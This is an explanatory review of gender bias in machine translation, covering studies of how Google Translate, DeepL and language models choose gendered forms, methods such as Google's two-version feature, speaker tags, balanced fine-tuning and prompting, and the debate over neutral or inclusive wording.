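Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, tested translation into English from Persian, Turkish, Finnish, Indonesian, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Most of their 3,950 sentences mention a man and a woman, followed by a pronoun that could refer to either. In one Turkish example, Sally and Adam are rivals, and the pronoun "o" (he or she) refers to the one who runs faster. Google Translate and GPT-4 both wrote "He runs faster."

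The table gives the results for sentences in which a stereotype could influence the choice. The remaining translations used "they", "one" or something else.

| Subject of the sentence | Google: "he" | Google: "she" | GPT-4: "he" | GPT-4: "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 75% | 19% | 60% | 22% |
| Leadership | 84% | 14% | 77% | 18% |
| Traits associated with women | 71% | 25% | 53% | 35% |

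Both systems used "she" more often for traits associated with women than for leadership, which shows that stereotypes affected them. But they used "he" more often than "she" even for those traits, so they also had a general bias toward "he".

Other sentences contained a clue to the pronoun's gender. For example, if Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music and one of them wants to be a professional athlete, the pronoun presumably refers to Isabella. GPT-4 got 89% of these sentences right and Google Translate 55%. Google Translate used "he" in 85% of them, although the correct answers were split almost evenly between "he" and "she". Always using "he" would have scored about 52%, so Google Translate was hardly using the clues.

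This was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result is mainly useful as a comparison. The two systems had similar defaults when there was no clue to gender, but GPT-4 was much better at using a clue when there was one, so both kinds of test are needed to compare them.

### Beyond masculine and feminine

WinoMT and most of the other tests count only masculine and feminine forms, but English speakers also use "they" for one person who is non-binary or whose gender is unknown. French has newer forms for this purpose, such as the pronoun "iel" and spellings like "un.e", which combines "un" and "une".

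*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) tested whether four language models would use inclusive French forms. Each of its 806 sentences about people at work has a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive French reference translation. When simply asked to translate, the models produced an inclusive form in between 0 and 5 of the 806 sentences. When the researchers told the models to avoid gender bias and explained the French forms, Llama 3.3 70B produced the most, in 86 sentences (about 11%), while Mistral 7B produced them in 2.

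For each job, however, 5 of the 13 English sentences give no clue to gender, so a masculine or feminine translation could also be right. The other 496 sentences, across all jobs, use a singular "they". Even if all the inclusive translations were among these, the best model would have used an inclusive form in only 1% of them without special instructions. French also has no agreed inclusive spelling, so the count depends on which forms the researchers looked for. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

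Hackenbuchner and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed "The assistant finished the work" to "The assistant finished their work". DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM produced almost no neutral translations in Greek, German or Spanish. In Dutch, which has a corresponding pronoun, GPT-4o produced a neutral translation 70% of the time and DeepL 7%.

### What the errors cost users

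These scores don't measure how much trouble the errors cause. *What the Harm?* (2024) tested this by asking 88 people, most of them professional translators, to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish and German. Some made the people in the text women, and others made the people in the same sentences men, as if a woman and a man had each needed their own biography translated.

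On average, correcting 250 sentences took 2 hours 27 minutes for the feminine version and 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine one. The participants had to change 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine but only 64 to make them masculine. Some of the changes fixed serious mistakes unrelated to gender, but the participants made such fixes in both versions.

The gap was smaller when the English contained a clue such as "she". In Italian, the feminine version of these texts took 36% longer to correct than the masculine, compared with 178% longer for similar texts without a clue. So Google Translate used the clues to some extent, but the feminine version still needed more correction. Among secondary-school students, who mostly changed only the gendered words, the feminine version took more than four times as long.

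The researchers also estimated what a translator would charge to correct one of the three Italian samples, which averaged 5,629 English words. If the price depended on the amount of editing, the feminine version would cost €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30. This 14% difference depends heavily on the price list, in which the rate rises once the editing score passes 10. The feminine version averaged 10.92, so with slightly fewer edits the two prices would have been the same. If the translator charged a fixed price per word, either version would cost the customer €177.30, and the translator would do the extra editing on the feminine version without extra pay.

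Every sentence in the study mentioned a person whose gender mattered, as in a biography or a CV, so the difference would be smaller in most other documents. But the participants knew they had to check the gender, whereas a woman who can't read the translation may not notice that it refers to her as a man. The study also found that a standard automatic measure of gender bias was only weakly related to the time and editing people needed, so a better score on such a measure may not save women much work.

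## What has been done to correct gender in translation?

A translation system can offer a feminine and a masculine version and label them, so that a woman who can't read the translation of her CV can still pick the right one. Google Translate began doing this in December 2018 for single words translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for whole sentences translated from Turkish into English. Other methods are meant to produce a single translation with the right gender.

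### Google's 2018 method for Turkish

Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes three steps for translating sentences.

1. A classifier decides whether the Turkish leaves a person's gender open. Google couldn't just search for the pronoun "o", because Turkish speakers often leave it out. "Biliyor mu?" can mean "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" but contains no pronoun. Google therefore asked people to judge thousands of Turkish examples and trained a neural network on their answers.
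2. If the gender is open, the system requests a feminine translation, a masculine one and one with no gender specified. It does this by putting a tag in front of the Turkish sentence. Google had sorted its training translations into feminine, masculine and ungendered ones and retrained the model with these tags, so "O bir doktor" with the feminine tag becomes "She is a doctor". The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.
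3. The system compares the results. It shows both versions only if one is feminine, the other is masculine and nothing else differs. Otherwise it shows only the translation without a tag, whatever gender that happens to have.

The third step often rejected good translations. The model had learned its feminine and masculine translations from different sentences, so one version might contain "really" and the other "actually", and the system would discard the pair. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries could take either gender, and the system offered two translations for only about 60% of those.

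### Translating first and rewriting afterwards

The 2018 method also needed a new classifier, with new human judgements, for every source language. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a replacement that translates the sentence first. If the translation uses "he" or "she" for a gender-neutral phrase, a second model, called a rewriter, produces the same sentence with the other gender. A final check confirms that nothing else has changed. Because the rewriter starts from a finished translation, it is unlikely to replace "really" with "actually".

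Google trained the rewriter on millions of pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, which it made by swapping the pronouns in ordinary English text. Swapping "he" and "she" is easy, but "her" can become either "him" or "his". For "I gave her her coat", a program would generate "I gave him his coat" along with wrong versions such as "I gave his him coat". A language model trained on millions of English sentences then picked the most natural candidate.

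Google trained the rewriter on the pairs in both directions, from masculine to feminine and from feminine to masculine. If the original text contained "she is a nurse", the rewriter therefore also learned from "he is a nurse", even if male nurses were rare in the text. Google also varied the capital letters and punctuation, which seems wise because a capital letter was enough to change the pronoun in Farkas and Németh's Hungarian tests.

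Swapping pronouns works well in English because few other words mark gender. In Spanish, the article, the job title and any adjectives may have to change too. Google used the rewriter for translation from Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, but extended the older three-step method to translation from English into Spanish.

### What a 95% reduction in bias means

Google evaluated the new method with a measure it called bias reduction:

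$$\text{bias reduction} = \frac{b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $b$ is how often a system chooses a gender that the original doesn't specify. If the old system does this 90% of the time and the new one 45%, the reduction is 50%. For Turkish, the reduction was 60% with the 2018 method and 95% with the rewriter. For Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, it was at least 90%. The decision to show two versions had an average precision of 97%.

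If Google Translate had originally chosen a gender for all 1,000 eligible Turkish queries, the 2018 method would have left 400 with a single gender and the rewriter only 50. This is a large improvement, but the measure counts every unsupported choice equally, so the score would be the same whether the remaining 50 translations all used "he" or were evenly split between "he" and "she". It also ignores sentences that specify a gender, so a system could score 95% and still use "he" for someone the original calls "she". Johnson doesn't describe the test sentences, and if they were short and mentioned one person, the result may not hold for longer texts.

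### What Google Translate does now

Google's current help page says the feature covers single words in several languages and, in fewer languages, short phrases and sentences that mention a person in a gender-neutral way. Google lists the versions alphabetically by label, which puts the feminine first in English. Google warns that users may see only one version when others are possible, and that the feature doesn't work with all the product's options.

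Google's feature had covered Finnish since 2020, but Google Translate could still produce a stereotyped translation of a very simple Finnish text. On 20 February 2025, for their review *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi and colleagues entered two Finnish sentences that use the neutral pronoun "hän" for a doctor and a nurse. Google Translate and its competitor DeepL both returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Google's feature may have failed because the text mentioned two people.

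Businesses can also use Google's translations in their own software. Deniz Albayrak tested this service in May 2025 by translating Turkish sentences into German and Spanish, and presented the results at the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026). When the Turkish gave no clue to gender, the service made about 17% of the job titles feminine. When a clue contradicted the stereotype for the job, the translation still followed the stereotype about half the time. These figures are rough, because Albayrak's program could determine the gender in only 57% of the translations from the three systems tested, and it counted some unclear cases as masculine.

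In February 2026 Google added alternative translations from its Gemini models, and buttons to get an explanation or ask a question. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) presents these features as help with idioms and tone and doesn't mention gender. A user could presumably ask for a feminine version, but she would first have to know that the translation referred to her as a man.

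### Tags for the speaker's gender

Before Google launched its feature, researchers had tried using tags to mark the speaker's gender. "I am happy" is "je suis heureux" in French if the speaker is a man and "je suis heureuse" if she is a woman. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) added a gender tag to the start of each English sentence in European Parliament speeches. Men had spoken about two-thirds of the sentences. They then trained systems with and without the tags for ten languages.

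BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. The French BLEU score rose from 37.8 to 39.3. Italian and Danish also improved significantly, by about 0.3 points each. Spanish, which should have benefited as much as Italian, dropped slightly, and Finnish got significantly worse.

In French sentences containing "I", which often mark the speaker's gender, the tags raised BLEU scores by 1.25 points for female speakers and 0.66 for male speakers. But across all French sentences, men and women gained almost equally, so correcting masculine forms can't explain most of the gain. Vanmassenhove and colleagues read the translations and found that the tags had also changed word choice, for instance between two French verbs for "think". A higher BLEU score is therefore weak evidence that a system gets gender right more often. Developers might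 also not want a system to choose a woman's verbs based on how other women speak.

*Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) got a similar benefit without training, by adding a short phrase indicating the speaker's gender to the text sent to Google Translate. On the same French test, the score for women rose from 39.02 to 39.95 and the score for men from 39.33 to 39.95. Both methods require someone to know the speaker's gender, and one tag per sentence isn't enough if a sentence mentions both a man and a woman.

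### Further training on 388 sentences

Balancing a whole training set is difficult, and reweighting it would still leave few examples of, say, female mechanics. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, instead gave already trained systems extra training that took only minutes. For this training, they wrote "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work", did the same for 193 other jobs, and translated all 388 sentences into German, Spanish and Hebrew.

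It also made the systems worse at translating everything else. A model that trains only on short sentences about people finishing their work starts to lose what it learned from millions of others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Saunders and Byrne tried two remedies. One adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L'(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{\text{old}})^2$$

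$L$ is the error on the new sentences, $\theta_j$ is one of the model's weights, and $\theta_j^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the extra training. $F_j$ estimates how much the original task depends on that weight, so changing an important weight adds a larger penalty. The constant $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

The other remedy keeps both models. The original model translates the sentence, and a program lists every version of that translation with different gender endings, such as "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for a doctor. The retrained model only chooses among these versions, so it can do little damage to the rest of the sentence.

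The table gives the share of WinoMT sentences with the correct gender, followed by the BLEU score on ordinary text.

| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60.1%, BLEU 42.7 | 49.6%, BLEU 27.8 | 51.3%, BLEU 23.8 |
| Full training on the 388 sentences | 85.3%, BLEU 36.5 | 72.4%, BLEU 25.3 | 72.6%, BLEU 22.5 |
| Training with the penalty | 74.2%, BLEU 42.2 | 67.8%, BLEU 27.2 | 65.2%, BLEU 23.3 |
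| Choosing among gender versions | 81.7%, BLEU 42.5 | 68.4%, BLEU 27.7 | 63.8%, BLEU 23.6 |

Choosing among versions kept most of the improvement in German and Spanish with almost no loss of general quality. It also worked on other companies' translations. The share of correct German translations from Google rose from 59.4% to 80.0%, although Saunders and Byrne had no access to Google's model or its data.

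They also tried a much larger balanced set, made by swapping the gendered words in real English sentences. It worked less well than a few hundred translations checked by a person, raising German accuracy only to 64.0% and lowering Hebrew accuracy to 48.3%. The original system had translated the swapped sentences and nobody had checked the results, so its mistakes probably ended up in the new labels.

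The models learned more than the genders of specific job titles, since German accuracy still reached 71.2% when Saunders and Byrne removed every job that appears in WinoMT from the training sentences. But the fully trained Hebrew system remained 21 points more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype than when it contradicted it. WinoMT also checks only the person the pronoun refers to. If a sentence contains "she" and a system makes both the doctor and the nurse female, it gets full marks, even though the sentence gives only one person's gender.

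Other developers have reduced forgetting by mixing ordinary text into the balanced examples, according to the survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021).

### Stating the gender in the prompt

A user can also tell a large language model which gender to use. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, automated this for sentences such as "The carpenter built the attendant a desk as a gesture of her love." First, a language model identified the carpenter's gender from the sentence with 99.3% accuracy. Then the researchers added the answer to the translation request, either as "carpenter (female)" or as an instruction to use the feminine form.

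The researchers tested five models on translation into German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The gender label in brackets improved the quality score in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and language, 14 of them significantly, but the average gain was only about 0.4 points on a scale where the models scored between 80 and 86. When they deliberately gave the wrong gender, every model did worse in every language.

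The score they used, COMET, estimates the quality of the whole translation, and they didn't report how often the gender was right. Another language model compared the translations and more often chose the ones made with the extra information, but that model had also worked out the genders. The results suggest that the method helps, but they don't show how many gender errors it removes. The method also allows only "male" or "female" as answers, so it would have to guess when a sentence leaves the gender open.

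### What each method requires

Michal Měchura started Fairslator in 2022. The tool looks for ambiguities in an English sentence that another system has translated into German, French, Czech or Irish. It then asks the user whom they mean and rewrites the translation to match. According to Měchura's paper at the 2026 workshop, the present version is only a proof of concept, and the University of Vienna is supporting a new, open-source one.

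| Method | What the developer needs | Change to the translation model | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Human judgements for each source language | Retraining with tags | Two versions |
| Google, 2020 | Ordinary text with swapped pronouns | None, but a second model rewrites | Two versions |
| Speaker tags | The gender of each speaker in the training data | Training with tags | One version |
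| Balanced training | A few hundred checked translations per language | Minutes of further training | One version |
| Gender in the prompt | A capable language model | None | One version |
| Fairslator | Rules for each pair of languages | None | A question, then one version |
| Neutral wording | Instructions and a few examples | None for some language models | One version |

Apple's *Generating Gender Alternatives* describes how a standard translation model can produce several gendered versions of a sentence without extra components or extra computation for each translation.

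Speaker tags, balanced training and prompts help mainly when the text or the user supplies the gender. Offering two versions, asking the user or using neutral wording can also help when neither has supplied it.

### Is there a technical fix?

Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers, 51 of which proposed a way to reduce gender bias, and found "no clear winner" among the methods. Most methods dealt with one situation and a few languages. Of the 133 papers, 118 worked with single sentences, 105 treated gender as either male or female, and only 40 used human evaluation. They argue that no single technical intervention could solve the problem, because people don't agree on what an unbiased translation would be and because language and social norms keep changing.

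Google's rewriter nearly eliminated unsupported gender choices in Google's own test, but offering two versions becomes impractical as soon as a text mentions several people. With $k$ people of unspecified gender, there are $2^k$ combinations. "The professor helped the kid" has four possible Spanish translations, or nine if each person can also have a newer gender-inclusive form. Savoldi and colleagues cite a study in which realistic sentences had more than ten. Fairslator copes better because it asks about each person, so four people require four questions instead of 16 translations. Still, few users would want to answer four questions about one paragraph.

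A method that corrects job titles can also leave other assumptions in place. In August 2024, DeepL, Google Translate, ChatGPT and Gemini all made the partner male when they translated "The girl met with her partner" into Italian, German and French. They usually made a boy's partner male too, so a masculine default may partly explain this.

The review's conclusion is much more convincing for sentences that don't specify gender than for sentences that do. If the original says "she", there is a right answer, and better models translate with the correct gender more often. Manna and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped one translation model do this. For the 2026 workshop, Xiaolan Xu, Sara Mendes and Yu-Yin Hsu tested two conventional translation systems and six language models on 495 Chinese sentences translated into Portuguese. In complex sentences with the job title before the pronoun,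 Google Translate was 49 percentage points less accurate for women than for men. DeepL got the gender right for only 24% of the women. The GPT, Claude and Qwen models showed almost no gap between men and women.

Xu and colleagues don't know whether size, instruction tuning or training data explains the difference, but these language models treated stated genders almost equally without any of the special methods in the table. When the Chinese gave no clue to gender, however, the systems still used masculine forms 78–93% of the time. Even a more capable model can't determine a gender that the sentence doesn't indicate, so someone has to decide what it should write in those cases.

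### Should translations use neutral forms?

A neutral translation would avoid both guessing the gender and giving a second version. English has the singular "they", and Italian can often use ordinary words that leave a person's gender unspecified. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) gives examples for a sentence about pensioners. The usual "i pensionati" is masculine, but a translator could write "le persone in pensione" (retired people) or "chi percepisce una pensione" (those receiving a pension). The second alternative is longer and sounds more bureaucratic.

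Savoldi and colleagues report promising results from language models given brief instructions and a few examples of neutral Italian. Smaller models are less successful at writing neutrally. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch in Italian, mostly kept the masculine forms when asked to make a text neutral.

Speakers disagree more about newly created forms, such as the Spanish "profesore" for a professor of any gender or Italian words ending in "ə". Supporters can point out that the masculine isn't neutral, since research cited by Savoldi and colleagues found that masculine job titles reinforce stereotypes and can affect women's success in those jobs. And neither "profesor" nor "profesora" is correct for a non-binary person.

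One objection is that using a new form means taking a side in a political dispute. If an English author writes "the professor" and the Spanish translation uses "profesore", readers may think the author supports a reform that the original never mentions. Some institutions also oppose neutral forms. People who want women to be more visible object too, since speakers of languages such as Spanish have fought for feminine titles like "la presidenta". Neutral wording can hide women even when the original mentions them. In another example from *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, the original describes "we women" as the most affected where there is war, but one neutral Spanish version refers only to "las personas más afectadas" (the people most affected).

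Joke Daems, Cynthia Van Hee and Alicia Van Muylem studied Dutch subtitles for *Sex Education*, a Netflix series with a non-binary character whom others call "they". A machine translation system turned all 19 uses of "they" as a subject into the plural "ze". The human subtitlers mostly used "hen" or "die", which some Dutch speakers have adopted as non-binary pronouns. In a survey of 77 viewers, the machine's version seemed the least suitable. The viewers were mostly young and came from the researchers' own networks, so other Dutch speakers may be less receptive to the newer pronouns.

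The same paper describes an earlier study of Dutch readers, in which non-binary pronouns didn't make a text harder to understand. Readers found "hen" awkward as a subject and liked the text less, but not if the text had explained that the person was non-binary and used these pronouns. This weakens the objection that new forms confuse people, at least in Dutch. It also suggests that readers accept new forms more easily when they can see a reason for them.

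A reasonable policy would be to keep any gender stated in the original, and to use a new form when the original refers to someone who uses an equivalent one. If the gender is unstated, ordinary neutral words seem the best default wherever they sound natural, because they add no information and few readers would notice them. Where no natural neutral wording exists, the system could offer several versions or ask the user. Savoldi and colleagues suggest letting users personalize their translations, but warn that a system might then have to store sensitive information about their gender. A setting that only records whether a user wants masculine, feminine or neutral wording for people whose gender is unstated would reveal less, since it needn't match the user's own gender.
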